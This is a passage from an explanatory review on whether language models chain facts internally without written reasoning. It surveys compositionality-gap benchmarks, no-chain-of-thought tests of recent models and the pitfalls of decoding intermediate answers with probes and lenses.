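# Whether language models break questions into steps internally, and whether those steps can be decoded

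## What internal decomposition means and how it could be observed

A language model computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a capable model continues with "8". A person working this out would first identify the animal as a spider, then recall how many legs a spider has. Researchers call these steps hops. "Spider" is the bridge entity, the unstated answer to the first hop that the second hop depends on. The prompt is a useful test case because the word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer. It comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 paper by the AI company Anthropic about its Claude models.

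A model performs internal decomposition if it computes "spider" somewhere inside the network and uses it to get to "8". Explicit decomposition means writing out the sub-questions, answering them and combining the answers. A model might also do neither and instead use a memorised link between spinning webs and the number eight, without computing "spider".

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, give a compact notation for these alternatives. They treat each fact as a relation $r$ that maps one entity to another, so that a two-hop question asks for

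$$e_2 = r_1(r_0(e_0)).$$

Here $e_0$ is web-spinning, $r_0$ maps an activity to the animal that does it, $e_1 = r_0(e_0)$ is the spider, $r_1$ maps an animal to its leg count, and $e_2$ is eight. A network could output "8" by applying $r_0$ and then $r_1$, or by storing the composite $r_1 \circ r_0$ as one relation and never producing $e_1$.

The difference matters to anyone who oversees AI systems by reading their written reasoning, because steps a model takes internally do not appear there. It also matters for factored cognition, the proposal to split hard questions into small written sub-questions, because a model that already splits questions internally may benefit less from it.

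### Tokens, layers, weights and activations

The models in question are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words, word fragments or punctuation marks, and keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) at each token position. This vector is the residual stream. The network consists of a stack of layers, and each layer reads the residual stream, computes something and adds the result back in:

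$$h^l = h^{l-1} + A^l + F^l.$$

In this formula, $h^l$ is the vector after layer $l$. $A^l$ comes from the layer's attention part, which moves information between positions, and $F^l$ comes from its feedforward part (often called the MLP), which processes information within one position. After the last layer, a fixed matrix called the unembedding converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

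A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers, and it produces one new token. Information moves up through the layers and from earlier tokens to later ones, never back. In the running example, the network has therefore read the whole description of the animal only once it reaches "webs", and it must have computed "8" by the top layer at "is". Any steps in between must fit into a fixed number of layers. Chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. It loosens this limit because each written token becomes input to further forward passes. "Without chain of thought" means that the model must answer at once.

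Weights are the numbers set by training, and they are the same for every question. Activations, which include the residual stream, are the numbers the network computes for each input. The weights must contain the fact that spiders have eight legs in some form, since the prompt does not supply it. If the network represents the fact that the animal in the prompt is a spider, it can only do so in the activations.

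### Four claims of rising strength

The statement that a model "breaks the question into steps internally" could mean any of the following:

1. The model answers the question correctly.
2. The bridge entity is present in the model's activations.
3. The model uses the bridge entity to reach the answer.
4. A researcher can read the general procedure from the model's weights.

The easiest evidence to collect is how often a model answers multi-step questions correctly when it isn't allowed to write out the steps. A careful test also asks each hop as a separate question, so that a missing fact isn't mistaken for a failure to combine facts. But scores don't show how the model reached its answers. In *When Do Decompositions Help for Machine Reading?*, Wei, Lawrie and colleagues (2022) nevertheless concluded from scores that models "can learn decompositions implicitly". They fine-tuned three families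 of language model (trained them further on a specific task) to answer multi-step questions about a supplied passage. With the full training data, no strategy that gave the model sub-questions or hints about the reasoning steps did reliably better than training on the plain question. Plain fine-tuning also overtook a written decomposition procedure without fine-tuning after somewhere between 100 and 500 examples.

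The scores don't establish that conclusion, because a network full of shortcuts could have earned the same ones. The written procedure was also at a disadvantage, since in 40% of the errors that Wei and colleagues sampled, a wrong answer to an early sub-question had made the later answers wrong. Other work suggests that shortcuts are a real concern. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) reports that on two sets of multi-hop questions, correct answers were associated with a direct dependency between the question's subject and the final answer. Consistent answers across languages don't settle the matter either, because a model could use different internal circuits for each language, as *Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) points out.

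To show that the bridge entity is present, a researcher has to decode it from the activations and rule out that it would have appeared anyway. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) did both. One of their prompts was "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. They applied the unembedding to the residual stream at the last token of the description and read off the log probability of the first token of the singer's name. They then compared this with the log probability of the same token when the description pointed to someone else, for instance with "Thriller" in place of "Superstition". In the LLaMA-2 models they tested, the right description gave the higher log probability in the later layers in about 70% of cases, compared with 50% by chance.

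Finding a piece of information inside a model doesn't show that the model uses it, because transformers look up many facts they may never need. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, illustrates this in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* with the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The network retrieves "basketball", "Chicago" and much else at the token "Jordan", before the word "sport" appears. "Basketball" would be readable at that position even if the rest of the sentence were about something else.

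*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* shows that a concept can be decoded from a model's activations even when changing that representation does not change the model's output. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages in an unnamed language, such as Spanish, with one of four tasks: name the language, answer a question that depends on it (such as naming a famous author who wrote in it), continue the passage, or judge whether the passage switches language partway through. A lens, which is a fixed map from activations at a middle layer to scores over the vocabulary, showed the language's name at similar rates in all four tasks. But when the researchers overwrote "Spanish" with "French" in the activations, only the answers to the first two tasks changed. The model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. A lens can also miss information that the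 model uses. When the task was to continue a text with line breaks at a set width, the lens showed no numbers, but the model still broke its lines at about the right column, so it must have tracked the line length in some form that the lens does not pick up.

To show that a model uses a suspected intermediate step, researchers have to change that step during the run and check whether the output changes as predicted. When Anthropic's researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", for example, the model answered "6". Yang and colleagues intervened more gently, nudging the activations towards a stronger recall of Stevie Wonder and checking whether the model's predictions moved closer to those it makes for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The predictions moved closer in about 60% of cases, again compared with 50% by chance, so the evidence that the model used the step was weaker than the evidence that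 the step was present.

An intervention could succeed even if the network takes no steps in sequence. Nanda considers the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". The network might work out in parallel that the topic is French and that the answer should be a capital, then add the two together to get "Paris". "France" would then be decodable, and changing it would change the answer, although the network never derived Paris from France. Nanda thinks this unlikely for the Anthropic results, because swapping the intermediate worked at layers where swapping the final answer did much less, but intervention studies still have to rule out this kind of alternative.

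Showing that a model uses an intermediate step on one question does not establish that it follows a general procedure. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They found both a two-step route through Texas and a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. But each of their diagrams holds only for a single prompt, because it takes as given the attention pattern the model computed for that prompt, and the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Nanda draws a related distinction between finding the variables a network stores and finding the algorithm that computes them. For example, knowing that the variable "spider" is present, and even that it affects the answer, does not show how the network computed it.

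Testing the claim about weights requires identifying the algorithm they implement. Good evidence would be a researcher identifying the weights that store the leg counts and those that pass the result of one lookup to the next, then using them to predict, before running the model, which new questions it will answer in two steps. A partial test is to edit the weights so that the model completes "A spider has" with "six legs". If the model composes facts, it should then answer 6 to the web-spinning question without further edits. If it has memorised the composite fact, it will still answer 8. Yang and colleagues note that existing editing methods mostly fail to carry changes through to dependent facts, and that if models recall complex facts whole, editing the basic ones will never be enough.

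### Intermediate answers and sub-questions

If a lens shows "spider" and an intervention confirms that the model uses it, we have recovered the answer to a sub-question. The sub-question itself, "which animal spins webs?", is still the observer's reconstruction, and other sub-questions fit the same readout. The network may have retrieved whatever is associated with webs, animal or not, or it may have narrowed down the animals using several cues at once, including legs. Decoding the plan would require recovering the operations and their order, such as finding the animal and then counting its legs.

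Most methods look for intermediate answers rather than intermediate questions, partly because the usual lens ranks single tokens, and no single token means "which animal spins webs?". One extension, published in *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, is a lens for the open model Qwen3.6-27B that ranks words and multi-word phrases such as "ice cream". Such a lens can still return only phrases that someone put on its list.

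Some experiments do detect something like an operation. In the Dallas example, Lindsey and colleagues found one group of internal features for "Texas" and another that they labelled "say a capital". Texas is an intermediate answer, while "say a capital" is closer to an instruction that hasn't yet received its input. The two could vary separately. Suppressing the features for Dallas weakened "Texas" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and suppressing the features for "capital" had the opposite effect.

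Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Chain-of-Thought*, tested for reusable operations more directly. They gave models worked examples of a two-step task, such as turning "fast" into "Slow" (take the antonym, then capitalise it), without showing the middle step. They averaged the activations over 100 such prompts and inserted the average into a bare prompt for just one of the subtasks, with no examples. Their measure of success was

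$$\text{strength} = \frac{\text{accuracy with the insertion} - \text{accuracy of the bare prompt}}{\text{accuracy with worked examples} - \text{accuracy of the bare prompt}},$$

so that 1 means the inserted vector did as much good as a set of worked examples. For Llama-3.1-8B it came to 0.92 for the antonym step and 0.24 for capitalising, with an average of 0.66 over six representative tasks. The activations thus held something that sets off "take the antonym" on new words, which is different from holding the answer "slow". How far this carries over to questions is less clear. The model had inferred the task from demonstrations, whereas the web-spinning prompt states its two parts in words.

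The nearest thing to a decoded question comes from Nanda's review. Nanda and two collaborators found that when Qwen 3.6 27B processed ambiguous sentences, such as a line that might be prose or verse, the lens readout included Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean". Suppressing those tokens made the model worse at choosing the right interpretation. Nanda calls the result preliminary, and the question is generic and does not divide a problem into parts. But the result suggests that a network can represent a question it is about to work out as well as an answer it has reached.

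### What "trained only to predict answers" covers

The phrase can describe two different training histories. One is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Some of that text contains written reasoning, such as worked solutions and step-by-step explanations, so the model practices writing intermediate steps by learning to predict them. But pretraining sets no target for the model's activations. It reinforces a representation of "spider" at a middle layer only to the extent that the representation improves the model's predictions. In *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of the field, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) call the emergence of multi-step reasoning from such simple training a key puzzle.

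The other training history is fine-tuning only on question-answer pairs, with no intermediate steps. Wei and colleagues trained their models this way in the plain-question condition. Those models were already pretrained, so the experiment cannot show what a network would learn from such pairs alone.

Commercial assistants are pretrained models that have also gone through post-training, which teaches them to behave as assistants. Their internal workings seem to form before post-training. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that the set of word-linked activation patterns in which its researchers found "spider" already exists in the pretrained model.

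## How well models answer multi-step questions without writing the steps

A model can know both facts that a two-hop question needs and still get the question wrong. Asked who the performer of "Imagine" was married to, it might fail even though it names John Lennon when asked for the performer and Yoko Ono when asked for Lennon's spouse. In 2022 Ofir Press and colleagues introduced a measure for this kind of failure, the compositionality gap. It is the share of questions a model gets wrong among those whose single hops it answers correctly:

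$$\text{gap} = 1 - \frac{\text{questions with both hops and the combination right}}{\text{questions with both hops right}}.$$

Suppose a model is asked 100 two-hop questions and, when asked each hop separately, gets both right for 80 of them. If it gets 30 of those 80 wrong when the hops are combined, its gap is 30/80, or 37.5%. The other 20 questions don't count, even if the model answers some of them correctly.

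Models often show such a gap when they must answer immediately, though *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) calls the earlier evidence mixed and hard to interpret. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) traces part of the problem to the second hop. Models combined facts reliably when the second hop was within their training distribution but failed when it wasn't, even though they knew the fact it required.

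### Right answers from systems that miss the parts

A model that answers a whole question but misses one of its parts has probably not gone through the parts. The compositionality gap leaves out such cases, but Tang, Ng and Tung (2020) looked for them in three of the best question-answering systems of the time. The systems read several Wikipedia paragraphs and answered a question that needed two of them. The researchers split 1,000 of these questions into sub-questions, checked the sub-questions by hand and gave them to the same systems.

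Systems failed at least one sub-question for 49.8% to 60.4% of the questions they had answered correctly. The range was 38% to 49% under a more lenient rule that accepted partly matching answers. In one example, the question asked when Guns N' Roses did a promo for a film in which Arnold Schwarzenegger plays a former New York detective. The system correctly answered 1999, but when asked which film that was, it chose *True Lies* instead of *End of Days*. It had probably found "1999" without needing to identify the film, because the date appeared near the band's name in the text.

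The compositionality gap is how often a model misses the full question after getting both sub-questions right. It can be small even when a model relies heavily on shortcuts. Going by the exact-match counts that Tang and colleagues published, the gap was only 9% to 18% for the three systems, so it would not have revealed their use of shortcuts.

These were specialised reading systems, much weaker than current models, and the paragraphs they read supplied all the facts. Some of the failures may also have occurred because the sub-questions were phrased differently from the questions the systems had trained on. But the result gave researchers good reason to stop treating a correct answer as proof that a system had worked through two steps.

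### Taking the shortcuts out of the test

Language models that answer from memory can take other shortcuts. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, illustrate them with the question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The intended steps are to recall that she was born in 1984 and then that the United States hosted the Games that year. But a model has seen "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" together many times, and could answer from that association. It could also ignore Johansson and name the United States because it is a common answer to questions about host countries.

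The researchers built a dataset called SOCRATES to rule out both routes. They chose facts that are well known separately but that people rarely combine in writing, such as a person's birth year and that year's Nobel laureate in literature. They left out cases where the answer was also linked to the subject more simply. This excludes the Johansson question, because she was born in the country that hosted the games. They also left out cases where the subject's name reveals the bridge entity, as "University of Washington" reveals its country.

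Next they searched about 4.8 billion documents from six public training corpora and dropped every question whose subject and answer appeared in the same document, which left 7,232 questions. The companies behind most of the tested models don't publish their training data, so the search was only an approximate check. But strong results on some question types held up when they extended the check to the web through Google Search.

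The last filters depended on the model under test. If a model gave the right answer even when "Scarlett Johansson" was replaced with "the person", the researchers assumed the answer might be a guess and discarded the question for that model. They also discarded responses that included the intermediate answer, such as "1984, United States". Of the remaining questions whose single hops the model answered correctly, they computed the share it also answered correctly in full. This share is one minus the compositionality gap, with the discarded cases excluded.

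Across 41 models, the best overall scores without written reasoning were 8.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 7.6% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 92.8% when it could write out its reasoning. Scores without written reasoning varied widely with the type of bridge entity. When the bridge was a country, as in a question about the national anthem of the country where a university is located, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 82.6% and GPT-4o 84.5%. When it was a year, they scored 6.7% and 5.7%.

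The overall score is low mainly because about 96% of the questions in SOCRATES have a year as the bridge. Only 166 have a country, because people and places appear alongside facts about their countries so often that the document search removed most of the candidates. GPT-4o would have scored about 45% on an equal mix of country and year questions, so no single percentage from this test measures how well a model combines facts in general.

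Yang and colleagues suspect that models do better on country questions because training text more often presents facts about countries together or already combined. That would make these questions easier without revealing their particular answers.

Scores were about three times as high on a comparison set that had nearly the same mix of question types but no filters against shortcuts. The researchers also examined Compositional Celebrities, a dataset that Press and colleagues had built from facts they thought unlikely to appear together. But in 85% of its questions, the celebrity and the answer appeared in the same document at least once in a single public training corpus. This figure may overstate how many questions a model could answer by a shortcut, since one shared document doesn't mean that the model learned the link. It may also understate the number, because the search covered only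 one corpus, didn't include every name for each celebrity or answer, and didn't count answers that a model could guess from the question's wording alone.

Larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones from the same family, and Yang and colleagues concluded that adding parameters would not be an effective way to improve this ability. Size matters more clearly among smaller models. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models on birth-year questions, and all of them scored at least 99.1% on those that needed only one hop. When the question went through another person, only the transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%. Most other models stayed near random guessing, and 500 tokens of background text erased most of the largest models' advantage.

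### Chains of unrelated facts

Newer models performed much better on a new test in January 2026, which used intermediate answers similar to the years that GPT-4o had failed on. A typical question is which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. The model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon.

The dataset builds on questions whose answer is a whole number, such as an element's atomic number, a person's age at death or a state's number of seats in the US House of Representatives. The second hop goes from that number to the element with that atomic number, the US state that joined the union in that position, or the winner of a Nobel Prize or an Oscar in the year 1900 plus the number. A third hop might lead to the state's motto or the winner's birthday. One three-hop question goes from selenium to its atomic number, then to a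 state, then to the state's motto.

Several design rules make the questions hard to answer without the steps:

- Every template has many possible answers, so always giving the most common one would score below 5%. The same holds for the intermediate answers.
- The facts in a chain have little to do with each other, so a model is unlikely to have memorised the combination.
- The descriptions are not already names for what they describe. "The 17th US president" fails this rule, because texts so often attach the phrase to Andrew Johnson that a model can treat it as his name, which turns two hops into one.
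- No question uses the same kind of step twice. This rules out asking which element has the atomic number of oxygen.

The second rule relies on judgement, with no document search like the one behind SOCRATES, which is a weakness given what happened to Compositional Celebrities. But a memorised link between Tesla and radon would have to make radon a better guess than a hundred other elements, and appearing in the same document would not be enough for that. Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model that should be decent at guessing, also scored very low on the two-hop questions.

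Missing knowledge also explains little of the failure, at least for Claude Opus 4.5, the model that went through the extra checks. It answered 99.7% of the single hops correctly, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing.

| Model and prompt | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4, best prompt format | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4, plain | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 7% |
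| Gemini 3 Pro, plain | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 34% |

The filler was a count from 1 to 300 placed after the question. On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance.

This drop at four hops is steeper than the earlier scores would suggest. If Gemini 3 Pro kept 60% of its correct answers with each added hop, it would get 60% on two hops, 36% on three and about 22% on four. The three-hop result fits this pattern well, but the four-hop result is lower, possibly because the model runs out of layers. The comparison is only rough, though, because the longer chains also use a different mix of facts.

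The choice of facts also affects the scores. Restricting the two-hop questions to facts the author considered more prominent raised Claude Opus 4's score with filler from 31% to 52% but lowered Gemini 3 Pro's from 60% to 53%. The author tentatively suggests that Gemini's score fell because it is unusually strong on award winners, a topic the restricted set left out.

Another caveat is that the Gemini scores would be too high if the service sometimes left the model's reasoning out of its responses. Users can't switch off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning, so the author supplied the beginning of its reply to make it answer immediately, and marked any response that came back with reasoning as wrong. The author put the chance of a significant overestimate at a bit under 10%. Replies were limited to 20 tokens, which left little room for hidden reasoning, and raising the limit barely changed the scores.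 The near-chance results on four-hop questions are also evidence against hidden reasoning, since a model that was writing out its steps should have answered some of those questions correctly.

### Filler tokens and repeated questions

Counting to 300 before answering can help a model recall who won a prize, even though the numbers contain nothing about the question. They add token positions, and at each one the network can process the question again before it answers.

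Filler gives the model extra positions but no extra layers, so the longest possible chain of operations between question and answer stays the same. The model can do more work in parallel, such as attempting the same recall at several positions. With filler, Gemini 3 Pro's three-hop score rose from 18% to 34%, so the number of layers cannot have been the obstacle for many of the questions it failed without filler.

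Repeating the question several times helped about as much as filler did. Repetition also lets the network process the early words after it has seen the later ones. In a single copy of "the element whose atomic number is the age at which Tesla died", the network processes "element" before it has seen "Tesla", but by the second copy it has already seen the whole question. This may explain part of the benefit, although the scores alone can't confirm it.

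Filler tokens don't improve scores on every task. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports September 2026 tests of an OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, without chain of thought ("no-CoT" in the title). On competition mathematics, 500 filler tokens added about 12 percentage points to a baseline of 77%. The gain on a set of difficult science questions was about 4 points. On a numerical test of strategic scheming, ten filler tokens lowered the score by 14 points, and longer filler mostly lowered it less.

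### Facts in the prompt and facts in memory

Every question in the January test required the model to recall facts from its weights. The author also ran a version without this requirement, giving Claude Opus 4.5 a table for each hop that listed every possible entry, such as the physics laureate for each year. The model then only had to find the matching row, read off the result and look it up in the next table. With the question and tables repeated, it correctly answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions and more than 75% of the four-hop questions.

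In the January test, every model had dropped to around chance by four hops when it had to recall the facts. So a model can fail to chain four recalled facts and still be able to follow four links given in the prompt. Scores from these two kinds of test should not be pooled, because finding a matching string in the prompt is much simpler than retrieving a fact from the weights.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model tested, scored 100% on a benchmark of 1,000 lookup questions with chains of up to ten hops. GPT-5.5 scored 63%. Filler made no difference to Astra's score because it was already perfect. The score does not mean that Astra can combine ten recalled facts, and the questions described below suggest that it can't.

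### Adding facts and chaining facts

A question can require several facts without requiring them in sequence. To add the age at which Rosalind Franklin died to the number of crusades, a model can recall both numbers at the same time and then add them. In the Tesla question, by contrast, the model can't look up the element until it has the age.

On questions asking for the sum of two recalled numbers, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 85.7% with the question repeated five times, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 89.0% with filler. A harder version asked for the element whose atomic number equals the sum. Strong models know the periodic table well, so this extra lookup should be easy, but Opus 4.5 fell to 7.3% and Gemini 3 Pro to 36.0%. The harder set also excluded sums that used atomic numbers as inputs, but those sums had been about as difficult as the rest, so the extra lookup is the more likely cause of the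 drop.

These questions originated in a January 2023 prediction that models would keep struggling to combine facts without chain of thought. In one test, models had to add the atomic number of uranium to the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly in all 128 attempts. In a harder test, they had to add the number of faces on a cube to Euler's age at death and name the element with that atomic number. Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly 80% of the time with filler and 20% without it, while Opus 4.5 never answered correctly.

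Models were also better at adding the results of N separate questions than at following a chain of N hops, though the author had expected a bigger difference. The number of facts in a question is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is for a model to answer internally. The number of facts the model can find only after finding another matters more.

### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 another tester wrote 24 questions by hand and gave them to GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The tester instructed both models to put the final answer in the first token, and OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens in any of the 540 responses from each model. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every question.

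Four of the questions form a progression. Each involves a city whose airport is named after an inventor, and asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname. The questions differ in how they identify the city.

| How the question identifies the city | Astra | Sol | Attempts per model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Belgrade, by name | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| The farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
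| The same, but "the longest river flowing through Ulm" | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The same, but "the birth city of Albert Einstein" for Ulm | 20% | 0% | 20 |

With 50 attempts, the difference between 70% and 62% could easily be chance, but the fall to 20% is too large for that. Einstein's birthplace is well known, so the drop seems to come from the longer chain rather than from missing knowledge. The tester estimated that when at least one of the facts is somewhat rare, Astra can handle roughly four or five hops and Sol two or three.

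The tester first suspected that Astra's other high scores without chain of thought came from training on the test questions. That explanation is much less likely here because the questions were newly invented. However, 24 questions are too few to establish an accuracy for multi-hop questions in general, and repeated attempts at a single question only measure how reliably a model answers that question. One possible explanation for the improvement is that Astra is a looped transformer, which passes its activations through the same layers several times and so may get several chances to retrieve a fact.

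### Measuring the limit in human time

Hops are hard to compare across tasks, so some researchers use human time instead. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a person would need to complete tasks at which the model has a 50% success rate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute estimated this horizon at 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol on mathematics problems without chain of thought. The institute cautioned that Astra's figure might be inflated if similar problems had been in its training data.

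*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* covers a wider range of tasks and arrives at an interval of 8 minutes to 1 hour, with 15 to 40 minutes as the most likely range. The interval depends heavily on an assumption. The team fitted a curve that relates Astra's success rate $p$, corrected for guessing, to the human time $t$ that a task takes. It can be written as

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k},$$

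where $h$ is the 50% horizon and $k$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On the 31 benchmarks with short answers, the fit gave $h = 2.5$ hours and $k = 0.276$. This is a very flat curve. Success falls from 80% to 50% only when tasks become about 150 times longer, from one minute to two and a half hours. Where a curve is this flat, raising or lowering the success rate by 5 percentage points near the middle doubles or halves the horizon. When the team resampled the data to estimate the uncertainty, the 95% interval ran from 13 minutes to far beyond the longest tasks in the set.

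The curve was flat because many of the benchmarks were too easy for Astra. It scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 in the full set, which also includes six with longer answers. The set had too few long tasks that Astra might have failed.

The team added ten hypothetical benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. This made the curve steeper, with $k = 0.554$, and lowered the horizon from 2.5 hours to 18.7 minutes. The interval of 8 minutes to 1 hour comes from this second fit.

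The result depends on how many such benchmarks one adds. With three, at 4, 8 and 16 hours, the median estimate is 43 minutes and the interval runs from 10 minutes to about 5 hours. With only one, at 2 hours, the upper end exceeds 200 hours. The lower end is around 10 minutes in both cases.

The team defended the zeros by arguing that a horizon of, for example, 32 hours without written reasoning is implausible, and that Astra already does badly on some short puzzles. It solved 31% of the sudokus and 15% of the KenKen puzzles, which are similar number grids. One critic replied that the data don't rule out a success rate of about 60% on tasks of two to four hours, and would say only that the horizon is probably above 8 minutes. The critic's argument is stronger, because Astra's failures on short puzzles suggest that its success depends more on the kind of task than on how long a person would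 need, and if so, a single horizon means little.

Results for individual benchmarks support this reading. Where a separate estimate was possible, horizons ranged from 15 seconds for KenKen to 2.6 hours for detecting sabotage from an agent's actions, with a median of around 2 to 3 minutes. The handmade questions fit the same pattern, since the ones Astra struggled with would take a person who knew the relevant facts less than two minutes. A half-hour horizon in mathematics therefore doesn't correspond to any particular number of recalled hops.

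### What accuracy leaves open

A network could get a perfect score on ten-hop lookup, as Astra did, either by following the chain one link at a time or by a faster method that follows many links at once. In the first round of the faster method, the network finds the entry that each table entry points to. In the next round, it looks up the result already found for that second entry, which gives the entry two links away. Repeating this doubles the distance each round, to four links and then eight, so the network could cover ten hops in about four rounds.

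A correct answer to a question about recalled facts might also come from a shortcut. SOCRATES filters out the shortcuts that its designers thought of, but a model might use others. Two of the handmade questions ask for a famous physicist, which leaves few plausible answers, so a partial clue might be enough to guess the right one. Sol scored 0% and 5% on those two questions, which suggests that guessing isn't easy, but a stronger model might make better use of the same clue.

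Researchers also can't tell from a wrong answer alone which step failed. On a question about a state's motto, a model that identifies the right state but recalls the wrong motto scores zero, the same as a model that never identified the state. When Gemini 3 Pro had to add six recalled numbers, its answer was within 10 of the correct total 75% of the time, although the typical total was close to 300. Exact-match scoring marks most of those answers wrong, even though the model must have recalled much of what it needed. Researchers have to look inside the network to find out which intermediate answers the model had.

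## Reading intermediate answers from a model's activations

At a middle layer, the residual stream at one token position is a list of several thousand numbers, none of them labeled "spider". Researchers have several methods for making this list readable. With a probe, they choose the candidate answers in advance. With a lens, the candidates come from the model's vocabulary, and with Patchscopes, the model generates a description of the activation in words. Any of these methods can produce a convincing "spider" even when the network never identified the animal.

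### Linear probes

A linear probe takes an activation $h$ and gives a probability for each label on a list, such as a list of animals:

$$p = \text{softmax}(Wh + b).$$

The softmax function turns scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. To fit the probe, a researcher runs the model on many prompts that describe an animal without naming it, records the activation at a chosen layer and position, and adjusts $W$ and $b$ until the probe picks the right animal as often as possible. If the probe is also accurate on new prompts, the activations carry information about which animal the prompt describes.

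A probe can output "spider" even if the network never worked out the animal. The activation at the token "webs" encodes that word, so if most of the spider prompts used to train the probe mention webs, the probe can learn the link from webs to spiders itself. Varying the clues makes this harder. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic's researchers built a probe for each unstated intermediate answer by averaging activations over prompts that hinted at it in different ways and asked different questions about it. They then subtracted the average over all intermediate answers.

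Hewitt and Liang, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), proposed a way to measure how much of the work a probe does itself. One of their tasks was to label words by part of speech. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random label and kept that label wherever the word appeared. No language model could have learned these labels beforehand, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

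$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

A probe that scores 97% on the real task and 95% on the control has a selectivity of only 2 points, and most of its score may come from memorising words. In part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were about as accurate as small neural networks and more selective, which is a good reason to keep probes simple.

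The control task also has problems. Each word keeps one label, so "love" must always be a noun or always a verb. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the best solution to such a task is pure memorisation, so the task doesn't resemble natural language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), selectivity was misleading. The paper's method scored 74.5% on random labels, only about 20 points below its score on the real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The likely reason is that activations encode which word is present, which is all a probe needs to predict the random labels.

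*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) evaluates probes by the length of the message needed to convey the labels to someone who already has the activations, rather than by accuracy. A probe that needs a complicated rule scores worse under this measure, without separate tuning for selectivity.

Studies of reasoning need controls for different shortcuts, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) is a good example to follow. Its probes predict whether inserting an activation from a written chain of thought into another run will recover the right answer. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting an activation's position in the chain.

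One of the paper's controls gives every activation at a given position the same random label, which a probe can learn only from position. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat the shuffled control, so they must have picked up more than position. The average margin was about 0.28 for the Llama model in the study and 0.26 for the Qwen model, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For two-hop questions, a comparable control would shuffle the bridge entities among questions with the same final answer, so that a probe couldn't succeed by decoding the answer and inferring the bridge entity from it.

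### Readings from random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows that probes can succeed on networks with random weights. It argues that research on neural networks has the same problem as a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Their analysis, standard for the time, made many comparisons without correcting for their number, and found regions of the salmon's brain that predicted the emotions in the photographs.

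In one of its experiments, probes predicted the sentiment of film reviews from the activations of BERT, an early language model, and of 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The probe on the trained model did much better than guessing at every layer, but a statistical test could not distinguish its performance from that of the probes on the random copies at any layer. A random network scrambles its input but preserves information about it, so a probe can still detect words like "terrible". When the probes labelled parts of speech instead, only those on the trained model's middle layers did better than those on the random copies.

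A third experiment tested whether Pythia-160m, a small model, represents where places are. A probe could explain about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude from the input embeddings, before any layer had run. After the embeddings passed through layers with random weights, a probe could still explain about 38%. The early trained layers did only slightly better than the random ones, but the difference was clear by the final layers.

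The random copies show how much of the information was already in the input, but they don't show that it is absent from the trained model. Researchers need to know how much the input reveals about "spider" because a word such as "webs" may suggest the animal before the network has computed anything.

The paper turns the comparison into a formal test. If $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the probe's score on the trained model and $T_1, \dots, T_B$ are its scores on $B$ randomised ones, then

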